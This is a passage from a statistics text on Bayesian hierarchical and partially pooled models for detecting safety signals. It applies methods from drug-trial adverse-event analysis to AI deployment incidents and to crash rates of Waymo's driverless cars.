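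Based on simulations with two to six trials, Pateras and colleagues recommend a prior that favours small values of η without ruling out very large ones. Röver and colleagues prefer to limit η to plausible values when trials are few. The choice depends on how confident the analyst is that effects cannot differ greatly. The earlier advice to choose a prior in advance and then try another also applies here, because if the conclusion changes with the prior, the data are too thin to support it.

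### An update tested at four insurers

The same reasoning applies when AI deployments run randomised comparisons. Suppose the developer of the insurers' base model releases an update, and each insurer gives it to a randomly chosen half of its members. The harm of interest is a wrong answer about the dose of a medicine, which is common enough for each insurer to record about 45 cases. The insurers' members may differ in age and health, but each insurer compares its own members with one another. (Without random assignment the comparison would need adjustments that a later section describes.)

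The ratios of the new version's rate to the old one's are 0.9, 1.2, 1.8 and 2.6. Each log ratio has a standard error of about 0.3, and the average ratio is 1.5. Because all four assistants use the same base model, the analyst might assume that the update has the same effect everywhere. The interval is then 1.12 to 2.01, and the update appears to be harmful.

But the four log ratios have a variance of 0.216, and chance explains only 0.3² = 0.09 of it. The remaining 0.126 is an estimate of η², so η is about 0.35. With this heterogeneity, the interval for the average effect becomes 0.95 to 2.36, which no longer excludes 1. The common-effect interval was too narrow because it was calculated as if the four products, each with its own instructions and users, were four samples of one product.

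A fifth insurer considering the update faces even more uncertainty, because it needs to know the effect in its own deployment. The analyst therefore has to add the variation between deployments to the uncertainty about the average. The resulting range, which Deeks and colleagues call a prediction interval, is 0.65 to 3.44. Even this range is too narrow, because four deployments give only a crude estimate of η. The fifth insurer would do well to give the update to a random half of its own members first and use the results from the other four insurers as a prior.

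## Borrowing information across kinds of harm

The meta-analyses of rosiglitazone pooled data on a few harms from dozens of trials. An analyst can also pool across the many kinds of harm recorded in a single trial. Odani, Fukimbara and Sato, in *A Bayesian meta-analytic approach for safety signal detection in randomized clinical trials*, counted 193 types of adverse event in three trials of one drug. If a drug did nothing and an analyst tested each type separately at the 5% level, up to ten would look significant by chance.

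The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Berry (2012), in *Discussion of "Multivariate Bayesian Logistic Regression for Analysis of Clinical Trial Safety Issues"*, calls this inappropriate for safety, because the more kinds of harm researchers check, the harder it becomes to show that a drug is unsafe. A hierarchical model instead uses the results for related harms to judge whether a difference is likely to be chance. Berry explains that if a drug seems to increase both nausea and vomiting, the evidence for each is stronger than it would be alone, but if only nausea rises, the evidence about nausea is weaker.

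### Forty event types in a vaccine trial

Scott Berry and Donald Berry proposed a model of this kind in 2004 and applied it to a trial of a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox. The trial enrolled 296 children aged 12 to 18 months. Control children received the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and a separate chickenpox vaccine six weeks later. The analysis compares the six weeks after the combined vaccine with the six weeks after the separate chickenpox vaccine (Murua and Nembot-Simo, 2018, *Approximate posterior inference for multiple testing using a hierarchical mixed-effect Poisson regression*).

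Separate tests of 40 event types in eight body systems found significant differences for irritability, rash, diarrhoea and measles-like rash, whereas chance alone would produce at most about two. None of the four would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction, which lowers the threshold to 0.00125, because the smallest p-value, for irritability, was 0.0025.

Berry and Berry's model has three levels. For each event type, θ is the logarithm of the odds ratio between vaccinated and control children.

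- **Event type:** within body system b, θ is exactly zero with probability π_b. Otherwise it comes from Normal(μ_b, σ_b²).
- **Body system:** each system's average effect μ_b comes from Normal(μ, τ²).
- **All systems:** the overall average μ has a vague prior centred on zero.

The model estimates both π_b and the averages from the data. If most event types in a system show no difference, π_b rises and the model assigns a lower probability to a difference in the remaining types. Grieve gives results with and without the prior weight on zero in *Applied Bayesian Approaches in Safety and Pharmacovigilance*.

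| Event | Combined vaccine (of 148) | Control (of 132) | p-value | Probability of an increase, no weight on zero | Probability of an increase, with weight on zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irritability | 75 | 43 | 0.0025 | 0.999 | 0.98 |
| Rash | 13 | 3 | 0.021 | 0.997 | 0.58 |
| Diarrhoea | 24 | 10 | 0.029 | 0.987 | 0.52 |
| Measles-like rash | 8 | 1 | 0.039 | 0.976 | 0.33 |
| Bite or sting | 4 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.93 | 0.10 |
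| Crying | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.34 |
| Constipation | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.03 |

With the weight on zero, the evidence is strong only for irritability. Murua and Nembot-Simo say that Berry and Berry kept diarrhoea too, but their own model keeps only irritability.

Crying and constipation have identical counts, but under the model an increase in crying is about ten times as probable as an increase in constipation. Crying is grouped in the same body system as irritability, while most other digestive events show little difference.

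The skin results are less reassuring. Measles-like rash, with 8 cases among vaccinated children and 1 among controls, scores no higher than crying, with 2 and 0. But the vaccinated children had just received a measles vaccine, while the controls had received theirs six weeks earlier, so a doctor would expect more measles-like rashes in the vaccinated group. The model gives the rash a low score because it pools it with eczema, hives and insect bites. Conversely, without the weight on zero, the model gives a 93% probability that the vaccine increases bites and stings. Body systems group harms by where they appear, which is only a rough guide to what caused them.

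Putting more weight on zero reduces false alarms but misses more real harms. Carragher (2015), in *A Comparison of Some Methods for Detection of Safety Signals in Randomised Controlled Trials*, simulated 500 trials with 450 patients per arm. In each trial, the treatment increased nine kinds of harm, so there were 4,500 real effects to find.

| Method | Real effects found, of 4,500 | False alarms |
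|---|---|---|
| Separate tests, uncorrected | 4,374 | 682 |
| Bonferroni | 3,258 | 12 |
| Hierarchical, no weight on zero | 4,492 | 582 |
| Hierarchical, with weight on zero | 4,303 | 9 |

These conditions favour the hierarchical models, because seven of the nine real harms made up an entire body system. Carragher reports smaller differences between methods when the simulated harms were unrelated.

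### Ten related harms in one regression

DuMouchel (2012), in *Multivariate Bayesian Logistic Regression for Analysis of Clinical Study Safety Issues*, takes a smaller set of harms that the analyst already believes to be related. The method fits the same logistic regression to each harm, with the treatment, patient characteristics such as age and sex, and interactions between them. In simplified form, the treatment effects on the harms are linked by

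β_k ~ Normal(B, σ²)

where β_k is the log odds ratio for harm k, B is the typical effect and σ measures how much the harms differ. If the effects look very different, the estimate of σ is large and the model borrows little. DuMouchel puts no special weight on zero for B, to keep the model sensitive to harm. Interactions do shrink towards zero, because a search for vulnerable subgroups produces many false alarms.

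The example pools eight studies with 5,752 patients and covers ten issues related to dehydration or kidney function. Thirst is the most common, with 543 cases among patients on the drug and 66 among controls. The most worrying is anuria, in which the body stops producing urine. All eight cases were in patients on the drug, but a regression without borrowing did not find a significant effect, because with no cases among controls, the data put almost no upper limit on the odds ratio and only a loose lower one. The typical odds ratio across the ten issues was 4.4, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 7.1. Borrowing reduced the estimate for anuria but narrowed its interval enough to exclude 1.

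In DuMouchel's simulations, borrowing cut the typical error in the log odds ratios from 1.07 to 0.47. The simulated data came from the same model that the method uses, so these figures show the gain when the harms are related as that model assumes.

Three comments were published with the paper. Berry's was enthusiastic. McEvoy and Tiwari (2012), who had reviewed versions of the method as statisticians at the FDA, raised two problems in *Discussion of "Multivariate Bayesian Logistic Regression for Analysis of Clinical Trial Safety Issues"*. First, the model treats the study as one more patient characteristic, like age, so it doesn't fully preserve the randomised comparison within each trial. Second, when a rare, severe harm is grouped with frequent, mild ones, the frequent harms have the most precise estimates, so they largely determine the estimate for the rare one. Anuria is an example,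 because much of the evidence that the drug causes it comes from patients who were thirsty.

Evans (2012), in *An Answer to Multiple Problems with Analysis of Data on Harms?*, worries that analysts who don't fix the group in advance could choose one that gives the conclusion they or their sponsor want. He also objects that the model added little, since all ten issues were already significant in the simple comparison. This second objection is weaker than it looks because the published intervals appear to treat the two arms as equal in size. The same calculation with the actual 3,110 treated patients and 2,642 controls gives intervals that include 1 for anuria, nocturia (urinating at night) and hyperkalaemia (high potassium).

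DuMouchel (2012), in *Rejoinder to "Multivariate Bayesian Logistic Regression for Analysis of Clinical Trial Safety Issues"*, accepts the criticisms and explains why picking harms after seeing their results is damaging. Harms chosen for their high odds ratios resemble one another because of how they were chosen, so the estimate of σ is too small and the model borrows too much information across them.

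### Adding trials to the hierarchy

Odani and colleagues address the first FDA criticism by adding a fourth level to Berry and Berry's model. Each trial has its own log odds ratio for each event type. These ratios vary around the event type's average, which in turn varies around the average for its body system. The model therefore compares treatment and control groups within each trial, as the meta-analyses described earlier do.

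They applied the model to three trials of tadalafil, a drug for urinary symptoms, with 1,199 patients. Simple pooling gave an odds ratio of 5.0 for pharyngitis (sore throat), with an interval of 0.6 to 43.0. The model reduced it to 1.3. Shrinkage strengthened the suspicion about back pain, raising its odds ratio from 1.7 to 2.0, because most of the 19 muscle and joint complaints were more common on the drug.

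Odani and colleagues recommend leaving out the weight on zero, the opposite of what Carragher's results suggest. In their simulations, the version without the weight found 88% of real harms, and 41% of its flags were false. Separate tests found 86%, with 56% of flags false, and the version with the weight found less than 20%. The results probably disagree because only six of the 193 event types in Odani's simulations were real harms, so the data for nearly all the others favored no effect. The two versions also need different cut-offs for flagging, since the estimated probability that tadalafil increases muscle pain was 0.98 without the weight and 0.59 with it.

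For AI, the choice of prior should depend on what changed. Retraining a base model probably alters almost every failure rate a little, so a prior that most effects are exactly zero makes little sense. That prior makes more sense when one database that an assistant consults is replaced, since this could well leave the rates of most harms unchanged.

A newer method groups studies partly according to their data. *Monitoring Adverse Events Through Bayesian Nonparametric Clustering Across Studies* (Yuan, Roberts and colleagues, 2025) divides five trials of treatments for skin and hair conditions into 23 cohorts, each with a count of serious events and an exposure time. The model assigns probabilities to many ways of sorting the cohorts into clusters. Cohorts in the same cluster share a rate, which the model updates as the insurers' analyst did. Pooling is complete within each cluster, but averaging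 over the possible clusterings, weighted by their probability, makes it partial overall.

The prior favours clusters of similar cohorts. Yuan and colleagues weighted each characteristic by judgement, using 10 for treatment and dose, 5 for the medical condition and 2 for sex. An analyst of AI incidents could describe deployments by base model, task and users instead. However, the gain over simpler methods may be small. When the simulated drug was clearly harmful, their method triggered a recommendation to reveal which patients were on it in 74.3% of trials, compared with 73.4% for an older method with the same false-alarm rate. Their method also analyses each type of event separately, so it borrows information across studies but not across kinds of harm.

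### A privacy leak on its own and beside others

Suppose one insurer turns on memory across sessions in its assistant for a random half of members, and both halves have the same number of sessions. The assistant reveals a member's prescriptions to somebody else six times with memory and twice without. The ratio is 3, but its logarithm, 1.10, has a variance of about 1/6 + 1/2 = 0.67, so the 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.6 to 14.9.

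The analyst also has counts for leaks of addresses, test results, appointments and bank details. With and without memory, they are 24 and 10, 18 and 9, 30 and 12, and 15 and 8. Suppose true log ratios vary between kinds of leak with a standard deviation σ of 0.3. The four other leaks then have an average log ratio of 0.79, with a variance of 0.06. As a prior for the prescription leak, this average has a variance of 0.06 + 0.3² = 0.15. Weighting each source by the inverse of its variance gives

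(0.79/0.15 + 1.10/0.67) / (1/0.15 + 1/0.67) = 0.85

or a ratio of 2.3, and the interval now excludes 1.

If the other leaks had instead been flat (15 and 16; 12 and 12; 20 and 22; 11 and 10), the same six prescription leaks would give a ratio of only 1.2.

| Leak | With and without memory | Read beside | Estimated ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 6 and 2 | Nothing | 3.0 | 0.6 to 14.9 |
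| Prescriptions | 6 and 2 | Four leaks that rose | 2.3 | 1.2 to 4.6 |
| Prescriptions | 6 and 2 | Four leaks that stayed flat | 1.2 | 0.6 to 2.4 |
| Misaddressed staff emails | 3 and 3 | Nothing | 1.0 | 0.2 to 5.0 |
| Misaddressed staff emails | 3 and 3 | Four leaks that rose | 1.9 | 1.0 to 3.8 |

The third row could be sensible scepticism or a missed harm, depending on what caused the leaks. If the four flat leaks came from faulty database permissions, which memory doesn't affect, they aren't evidence about prescriptions leaking through memory. Grouping them all under "privacy" would then hide a true signal. Collecting more data helps slowly, since even 60 prescription leaks against 20 would still give an estimate of only 2.1.

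The last row shows a false alarm spreading. Staff sometimes email a transcript to the wrong person, which has nothing to do with the assistant's memory. The counts are equal, yet the estimate almost doubles because somebody filed these emails under privacy.

A larger σ limits the damage but widens the intervals. With σ at 1.0, the estimate for the emails falls to 1.3, but the interval for prescriptions grouped with the rising leaks widens to 0.7 to 9.9. Estimating σ from the data offers less protection than it seems to, because the four common leaks agree closely, which suggests a small σ, and six emails are too few to show otherwise. Misplacement would be visible for a harm with plenty of data, but it is hardest to detect for the rare harms that most need borrowed information.

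### Grouping AI harms by outcome or by cause

Grouping side effects by body system works tolerably well in drug safety because a drug that irritates the stomach lining is likely to cause several digestive complaints. But Odani and colleagues caution that events in one system aren't necessarily related. In *Type-1 Error Control in Safety Signal Detection in Clinical Trial Data*, Fries, Li and Sanchez-Kam (2017) ask whether the MedDRA hierarchy is the best grouping available.

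The case for AI outcome categories is weaker. A privacy leak can come from memorised training data, a malicious instruction hidden in an email, or an ordinary permissions error. An update that fixes one of these may leave the other two unchanged. A single failure can also produce harms in several categories. A chatbot that agrees too readily with its users might encourage self-harm, endorse a dangerous diet and approve a ruinous investment. An outcome taxonomy would separate these three harms, although they are the ones most likely to rise together after a bad update.

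Grouping incidents by cause is therefore the better basis for borrowing when the question is what a change to a system did. However, public reports often omit the cause, and coders find it harder to agree on than the harm. The reasoning can also become circular, because investigators who already suspect the memory feature may attribute doubtful leaks to it, and the resulting group will confirm their suspicion. To reduce this risk, the people who assign causes should not know which version of the system was involved, where the logs allow this.

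Grouping by outcome may be the only option for public incident reports, but it creates a problem that randomised trials don't have. News coverage of one privacy scandal can prompt reports of every kind of privacy leak. Because reports of these related harms would rise together, a hierarchical model would raise all the estimates, even though only the probability of reporting had changed.

One event can also be counted more than once under either grouping. DuMouchel's model assumes that different harms in the same patient are independent after accounting for treatment and patient characteristics, and the paper warns that intervals may be too narrow if they are not. If one faulty answer reveals a member's address, prescriptions and bank details, an analyst who records it under three kinds of leak creates three signals that seem to support each other but come from the same failure. Each failure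 should count towards only one of the harms in a group.

Developers can test a grouping before using it. Evans suggests deriving groups from one set of data and applying them to another. Developers run many model versions through the same safety tests, so they could check which failures tend to rise and fall together across versions, and use those groups for incidents in deployment. Where the tests show no such pattern, estimating a severe harm separately and accepting the wide interval is safer than letting frequent, minor complaints determine the estimate.

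## Fitting a pooled model to deployments with known exposure

Operators often lack a randomised comparison like the insurer's test of its assistant's memory, but they usually have usage logs, which a regulator may be able to demand. With logs, the analyst knows the exposure for each count and can estimate harm rates directly.

The hand calculation for the four insurers used one gamma prior for all of them. An operator with dozens of deployments knows more than that: which base model each one uses, what people use it for, and which software version it ran in each month. A hierarchical model can include all of this:

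y ~ Poisson(E × λ)

log λ = μ + m + s + v + d

Here y, E and λ are the incident count, exposure and incident rate for one row of data, which covers one deployment running one version. The overall level is μ, and the other terms adjust for the row's base model (m), setting (s), version (v) and deployment (d). The terms are added on the logarithmic scale, so an adjustment of x multiplies the rate by e^x. If the overall rate is 0.5 per million sessions and the four adjustments are 0.2, −0.3, 0.4 and 0, the row's rate is 0.5 × e^0.3 = 0.67 per million sessions.

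The model gives each kind of adjustment a normal distribution with a mean of zero and estimates a separate standard deviation for each kind from the data. It can therefore pool versions almost completely if they differ little, while still letting settings differ.

Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, fitted almost the same model to 648 crashes of Waymo's driverless taxis, which had driven about 116 million miles in four US metropolitan areas. The model has terms for the city, the software version and combinations of the two, and its results illustrate several choices an operator faces.

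### Choosing the unit of exposure and the terms

The model assumes that doubling the exposure doubles the expected number of incidents, so the analyst needs a unit of exposure for which this is roughly true. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, suggest miles, task-hours or tool calls. For an agent that might delete files, tool calls are better than sessions, because a session may contain anywhere from two calls to two hundred. Miles are imperfect because some are driven without a passenger who could be injured. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that this is true of nearly half of Waymo's miles in California. An imperfect unit is still much better than none. For example, Enrico (2026), in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*, reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles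 tripled as its fleet grew, but the rate per mile fell.

The exposure also has to be as detailed as the counts. Jang had crash counts for each software version but took the mileage from city totals. The most common version has a fitted crash rate about 14 times that of an older one, perhaps only because the older version drove few miles. Jang also assigned Austin 6.3% of the miles, its share of all miles driven up to December 2025. But the service there was growing fast, and the totals Waymo published three months later imply that Austin had about 11% of the four areas' miles in early 2026. Austin's apparent rate of 10.15 crashes per million miles, the highest of the four, is therefore probably too high.

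A pooled model can separate two terms only if they vary separately. All four insurers use the same base model, so the operator cannot tell from their data how much of their common rate is due to that model. That would require deployments on at least two base models, and preferably many more. If each insurer also ran its own version all year, the pooled model could not distinguish the version term from the deployment term. The most useful logs have several versions in one deployment and the same version in several deployments.

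Known differences between deployments, such as the share of members over 75, can enter the model as covariates, which are extra terms with their own coefficients. The deployments then need to be exchangeable only after the model adjusts for those differences. *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026) takes this approach with about a hundred models of hard disk drive. It estimates each drive model's failure rate from the manufacturer, capacity and year of introduction, then adjusts that estimate using the drive model's own record.

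Four deployments cannot support many covariates. Jang used six, including rainfall and intersection density, with a prior standard deviation of 0.5 on each coefficient. Data from 648 crashes reduced the standard deviations only to between 0.34 and 0.47. One or two covariates, chosen in advance, would be plenty for the insurers.

The standard deviations of the adjustments need priors too. Jang first tried half-normal priors with a scale of 1, but the resulting intervals for new cities spanned several orders of magnitude. Jang then reduced the scale to 0.5 for cities and versions and to 0.3 for their combinations. Even with a standard deviation of 0.5, 95% of deployments would range from 0.4 to 2.7 times the typical rate. Jang estimated the standard deviation between cities as 0.38 ± 0.29. The prior alone has a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.30, so the data from the four cities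 added almost no information about it.

### How much exposure the prior adds

The strength of a prior is easier to see in the simpler gamma model, because the second parameter has the same unit as the exposure and the analyst can read it as borrowed exposure. The priors in the next table all have a mean of 0.5 incidents per million sessions and differ only in strength.

| Prior | Borrowed sessions (millions) | A | B | C | D |
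|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma(20, 40) | 40 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Gamma(2, 4) | 4 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Gamma(0.2, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.14 | 1.57 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| None (raw rates) | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

B's estimate triples from the strongest prior to the weakest, while D's hardly changes. With the Gamma(20, 40) prior, B's million sessions get only 1/41 of the weight, so its two incidents barely change the estimate.

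A hierarchical model would estimate the prior's strength from the data, but four deployments are too few to estimate it precisely. The insurers' counts are 18 times as probable under Gamma(2, 4) as under Gamma(0.2, 0.4), which is fairly good evidence against the weakest prior. They are only 3 times as probable under Gamma(20, 40) as under Gamma(2, 4), and slightly more probable still if all four insurers have exactly the same rate. The choice between 0.54 and 0.80 as B's estimate is therefore mostly a matter of judgement, and the analyst should report both.

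Viele (2026) warns in *Guide to the Draft FDA Bayesian Guidance 2026* that a very weak prior, chosen to let the data decide, can become very informative when every outcome is the same. If all five patients in a small trial respond to a treatment, one common type of nearly flat prior leads to near-certainty that more than 99.9% of all patients would respond.

Gamma(0.2, 0.4) has this fault at insurer A. After just one million sessions without an incident, it gives a 63% probability that A's true rate is below 0.05 incidents per million sessions, a tenth of the average. With Gamma(2, 4), the probability is 3%. The weak prior favors very low rates from the start, since it puts half its probability below 0.05 before A has handled any sessions.

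### Borrowing from earlier deployments under the FDA's draft guidance

Drug companies face the same question when they want to use old trials to support a new one. The FDA published draft guidance on this in January 2026 and announced it in *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026). The guidance covers trials of drugs and biological products, and it isn't binding even there. But much of its advice would suit an operator who wants to base a prior for a new deployment on existing ones.

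The guidance measures a prior's influence by its effective sample size, the number of patients who would provide as much information as the prior. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (Ji, 2026) gives this as a + b for a proportion with a Beta(a, b) prior. For an incident rate with a gamma prior, the equivalent is the borrowed exposure.

Hogan Lovells' *FDA signals long-awaited embrace of Bayesian methods in drug and biologic trials* notes that the guidance prefers this measure to the increase in false positives. False positives are a difficult measure because, as Viele explains, a trial that borrows has no single false-positive rate. Borrowing makes false positives rarer when old and new data agree and more common when they diverge.

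Suppose a fifth insurer launches the assistant. The first four had 20 incidents in 42 million sessions, so borrowing their records in full gives the prior Gamma(20, 42). This prior has an effective sample size of 42 million sessions, more than any one of the four insurers had. The analyst can reduce the effective sample size by discounting the old records. If they get a tenth of their weight, the prior becomes Gamma(2, 4.2), which is almost the prior that the analyst first chose by hand.

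Using a fixed weight like this is called static discounting. In dynamic discounting, the weight depends on how well the new data match the old. This can be done, for example, with a mixture prior that puts 80% on Gamma(20, 42) and 20% on the much weaker Gamma(1, 2). If the fifth insurer has one incident in its first million sessions, the weight on the old records rises to 84% and the estimate is 0.52 incidents per million sessions. If it has five, the weight falls to 21% and the estimate is 1.70, compared with 0.58 under full borrowing.

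Five incidents would seriously conflict with the prior. Under Gamma(20, 42), the chance of five or more in a million sessions is about 1 in 5,000. The mixture limits how much this conflict distorts the estimate, but the analyst should also find out what is different about the fifth insurer, such as older members or altered instructions.

The guidance is also meant to prevent companies from borrowing selectively. In its short summary, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026), the FDA asks companies to justify the prior in advance and to consider the quality and relevance of outside data. Hogan Lovells adds that they must look for all relevant data, including unfavourable studies. According to Cytel's *FDA's Bayesian Guidance*, they should choose the discounting method before they see the results of the trials they will borrow from. An operator has usually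 seen its own incident counts already, but it could ask someone who hasn't seen them to set the weight.

### One faulty update and twelve incidents

So far, the model treats incidents as independent once it has the rate. Suppose that one faulty update to D's assistant caused all 12 of D's incidents. Treating them as 12 independent events in 30 million sessions gives a 95% interval of 0.21 to 0.70 per million, which is too narrow because they amount to a single event. If every faulty update harmed exactly 12 members, the interval for the harm rate would be 0.01 to 2.2 per million. The real uncertainty is even greater, because the next update might harm two members or two thousand.

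A rough correction is to divide both D's incidents and its exposure by 12, which leaves one event in 2.5 million sessions. D's raw rate is still 0.4 per million sessions, but with the Gamma(2, 4) prior, that rate's weight in the estimate falls from 88% to 38%.

Clusters of this kind are easy to produce in AI services. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) notes that one failure in the cloud systems that run language models can disrupt thousands of customer requests. The resulting counts vary more than a Poisson model allows, which statisticians call overdispersion. A simple check is

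φ = [sum of (y − expected)² / expected] / (number of rows − number of fitted parameters)

which should be close to 1 if the Poisson model is right.

Pan and colleagues calculated the dispersion parameter φ for monthly disengagements, occasions when a car left self-driving mode during tests on California roads. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021) had earlier studied the same two years of tests, for which the companies had to report both disengagements and mileage. φ was 1.09 for Cruise and 1.12 for Zoox, but 2.03 for Waymo and 2.99 for Pony AI. The usual correction multiplies the standard errors by √φ. Waymo's disengagement rate appeared to fall by 2.1% a month, with a standard error of 1.1 percentage points. The correction raises that standard error to 1.6 points, so the fall could easily be due to chance.

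Overdispersion also affects how much to borrow. In a simpler calculation, Jang measured how much crash rates varied within each city across versions and quarters. This gave a prior equivalent to about 56 million miles of data, so Phoenix's own record of 134 crashes in 47 million miles gets a weight of 46%. If crashes within a city followed a Poisson distribution, the same method would give a prior equivalent to less than 1 million miles, and Phoenix's record would get a weight of 98%. Some of the extra variation is probably an artefact of the missing mileage by version, but the 134 crashes may still provide only as much information as a far smaller number of independent crashes.

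The negative binomial distribution accounts for the extra variation. Its variance is μ + μ²/k, where μ is now the expected count and a smaller k means more overdispersion. Lambros and Wilson (2026) used it in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* to analyze 6,639 incidents involving language models, mostly security flaws, and also corrected for mistakes by the models that classified the incidents. Their data don't include exposure, so the results rank types of incident but don't give the risk per use.

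### Deployments that fail together

A negative binomial model gives every row its own extra variation. This is wrong if an update to the shared base model raises the rate at all four insurers in the same month. Suppose each insurer expects 5 incidents and k is 2. The expected total is 20 in every case, but its standard deviation depends on how the extra variation arises:

| Assumption | Standard deviation of the total |
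|---|---|
| Poisson, no extra variation | 4.5 |
| Negative binomial, separate for each insurer | 8.4 |
| The same variation, shared by all four | 14.8 |

The remedy is a cluster term, an additional adjustment to log λ shared by all rows that received the same update. Without it, the model would treat a simultaneous jump at four insurers as four independent pieces of evidence that their assistants are dangerous. The analyst needs monthly or weekly counts to fit this term, because annual totals hide the timing.

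A shared base model also limits what the operator can learn about other models. Suppose log rates vary with a standard deviation of 0.4 between base models and 0.3 between deployments on the same one. The correlation between two deployments that share a model is then

0.4² / (0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.64

For predicting the rate on a different base model, n such deployments are equivalent to n / [1 + (n − 1) × 0.64] independent ones. Four are equivalent to 1.4, and a hundred to only 1.6. All hundred help predict the rate for another deployment on the same model, so a long safety record is much better evidence about a new customer's deployment on that model than about a new model.

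The correlation also matters within a single deployment. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together. If an assistant and its checker each miss 10% of emergencies and their errors are independent, 1% of emergencies get past both. That share could be close to 10% if the checker is a copy of the same model with the same blind spots.

When investigators know the cause of each incident, they can apply the earlier rule of one record per cause per deployment. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) groups incidents more broadly, into failure modes, and lists each mode once. A mode is broad enough to recur in other tasks but narrow enough to have a specific fix. This list is good for engineers but too coarse for estimating a rate. If one update in March and another in September cause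 the same kind of failure, the list has one entry where the rate estimate should count two.

### Crash rates of driverless cars

Driverless cars are the AI systems with the best public record of both harm and exposure. Companies must report crashes to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, and Waymo also publishes its mileage. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo gives these rates for crashes in which anyone reported an injury:

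| Area | Miles (millions) | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 |

The overall rate is 82% lower than the human rate. The rate of crashes with a serious injury or a death is 95% lower, with about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Estimates of this rate for individual cities are much less certain because these crashes are rare. Atlanta has had none, but by the rule of three its rate could still be as high as 3/8.6 = 0.35 per million miles, above the human rate of 0.22.

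The human figures come from police reports on passenger vehicles in the same counties. Waymo weights them towards the areas where its cars drive most. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* used the same method at 56.7 million miles. Waymo then raises the human injury figure because about 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police. That adjustment is uncertain and may vary between cities, but without it the human rate would be about 2.6, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

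*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), provides an outside check using about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS removed duplicates and incidents that weren't real crashes, about a quarter of the records, and then kept only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Waymo had 64 of these, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, as TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports. Waymo's rate was 68% lower for all such crashes and 81% lower for injury crashes, close to Waymo's own figure of 82%.

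The two sources differ more on individual cities. In San Francisco, IIHS found 35% fewer police-reportable crashes, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. The two figures cover different types of crashes and different years, and Waymo's weighting tends to raise the human crash rate used for comparison where its cars drive in busy districts. In Austin, IIHS found a crash rate 4% higher than human drivers', but the sample was small.

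People also disagree about the comparison group. The average human driver includes people who are drunk, tired or driving old cars. Waymo defends using the average because it represents the driving its cars replace. Jang cites a study of insurance claims in which Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars, so the age of the cars explains little of the gap. No public mileage data would allow the same comparison with sober drivers or human taxi drivers.

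Some safety advocates call Waymo's data incomplete, as Hawkins (2026) reports. Their criticism is fair for harms other than collisions, because Waymo's comparison includes only crashes in which something touched its car. It would omit a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance. The bigger gap is that companies other than Waymo don't disclose their driverless miles. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes by Cruise and 10 by Zoox but could not calculate a rate for either without those miles.

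### Testing the model on data it has not seen

The best test of a pooled model is to leave out one deployment, fit the model to the others and forecast the missing one. Jang tested his model of crash frequency this way, leaving out each of the four cities in turn. An earlier hierarchical model, in *Divergent Effects of Factors on Crashes under Autonomous and Conventional Driving Modes* (2021), grouped crashes by company and year, but it analysed their type and severity, not their frequency.

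The score is the logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual count, so values closer to zero are better. A single rate for all cities scored −133 in total, and partial pooling scored −28. Most of the difference comes from Phoenix. The combined rate of the other three cities implies about 345 crashes there, with a narrow margin of error, but Phoenix had 134. Partial pooling did better mainly because it allowed for a wide range of rates. It gave the actual count a probability of about 1 in 320, which is reasonable when hundreds of counts are plausible.

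Jang also had the model share more information between cities with similar roads and traffic. This didn't improve the score, and simulations suggested that detecting a benefit reliably would take about twelve cities.

A model with a good score can still make implausible forecasts for new deployments. Jang's median forecasts for Miami, Denver and Boston are between 0.7 and 1.2 crashes per million miles, while the four existing cities had between 2.9 and 10.2. The fitted overall level is about 1 crash per million miles, and the most common software version multiplies it by 6. The forecasts seem to be low because they leave that version out, even though a new city would probably use it or its successor. A forecast for a new deployment should specify the software version that the deployment will run.

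Waymo's releases also allow a test on a later period. Its figures up to March 2026 imply 156 injury crashes and those up to June imply 183, a difference of 27 new crashes if Waymo didn't reclassify older ones. The next table compares these 27 crashes with three forecasts from the March figures. The partially pooled forecast uses a gamma prior fitted to the five cities, with a mean of 0.71 injury crashes per million miles and a strength of about 111 million miles.

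| Area | Crashes, April to June | Forecast from the city's own rate | Forecast from the overall rate | Partially pooled forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 11 | 13.9 | 10.8 | 11.8 |
| San Francisco | 8 | 10.8 | 10.8 | 10.8 |
| Phoenix | 6 | 6.6 | 8.2 | 7.5 |
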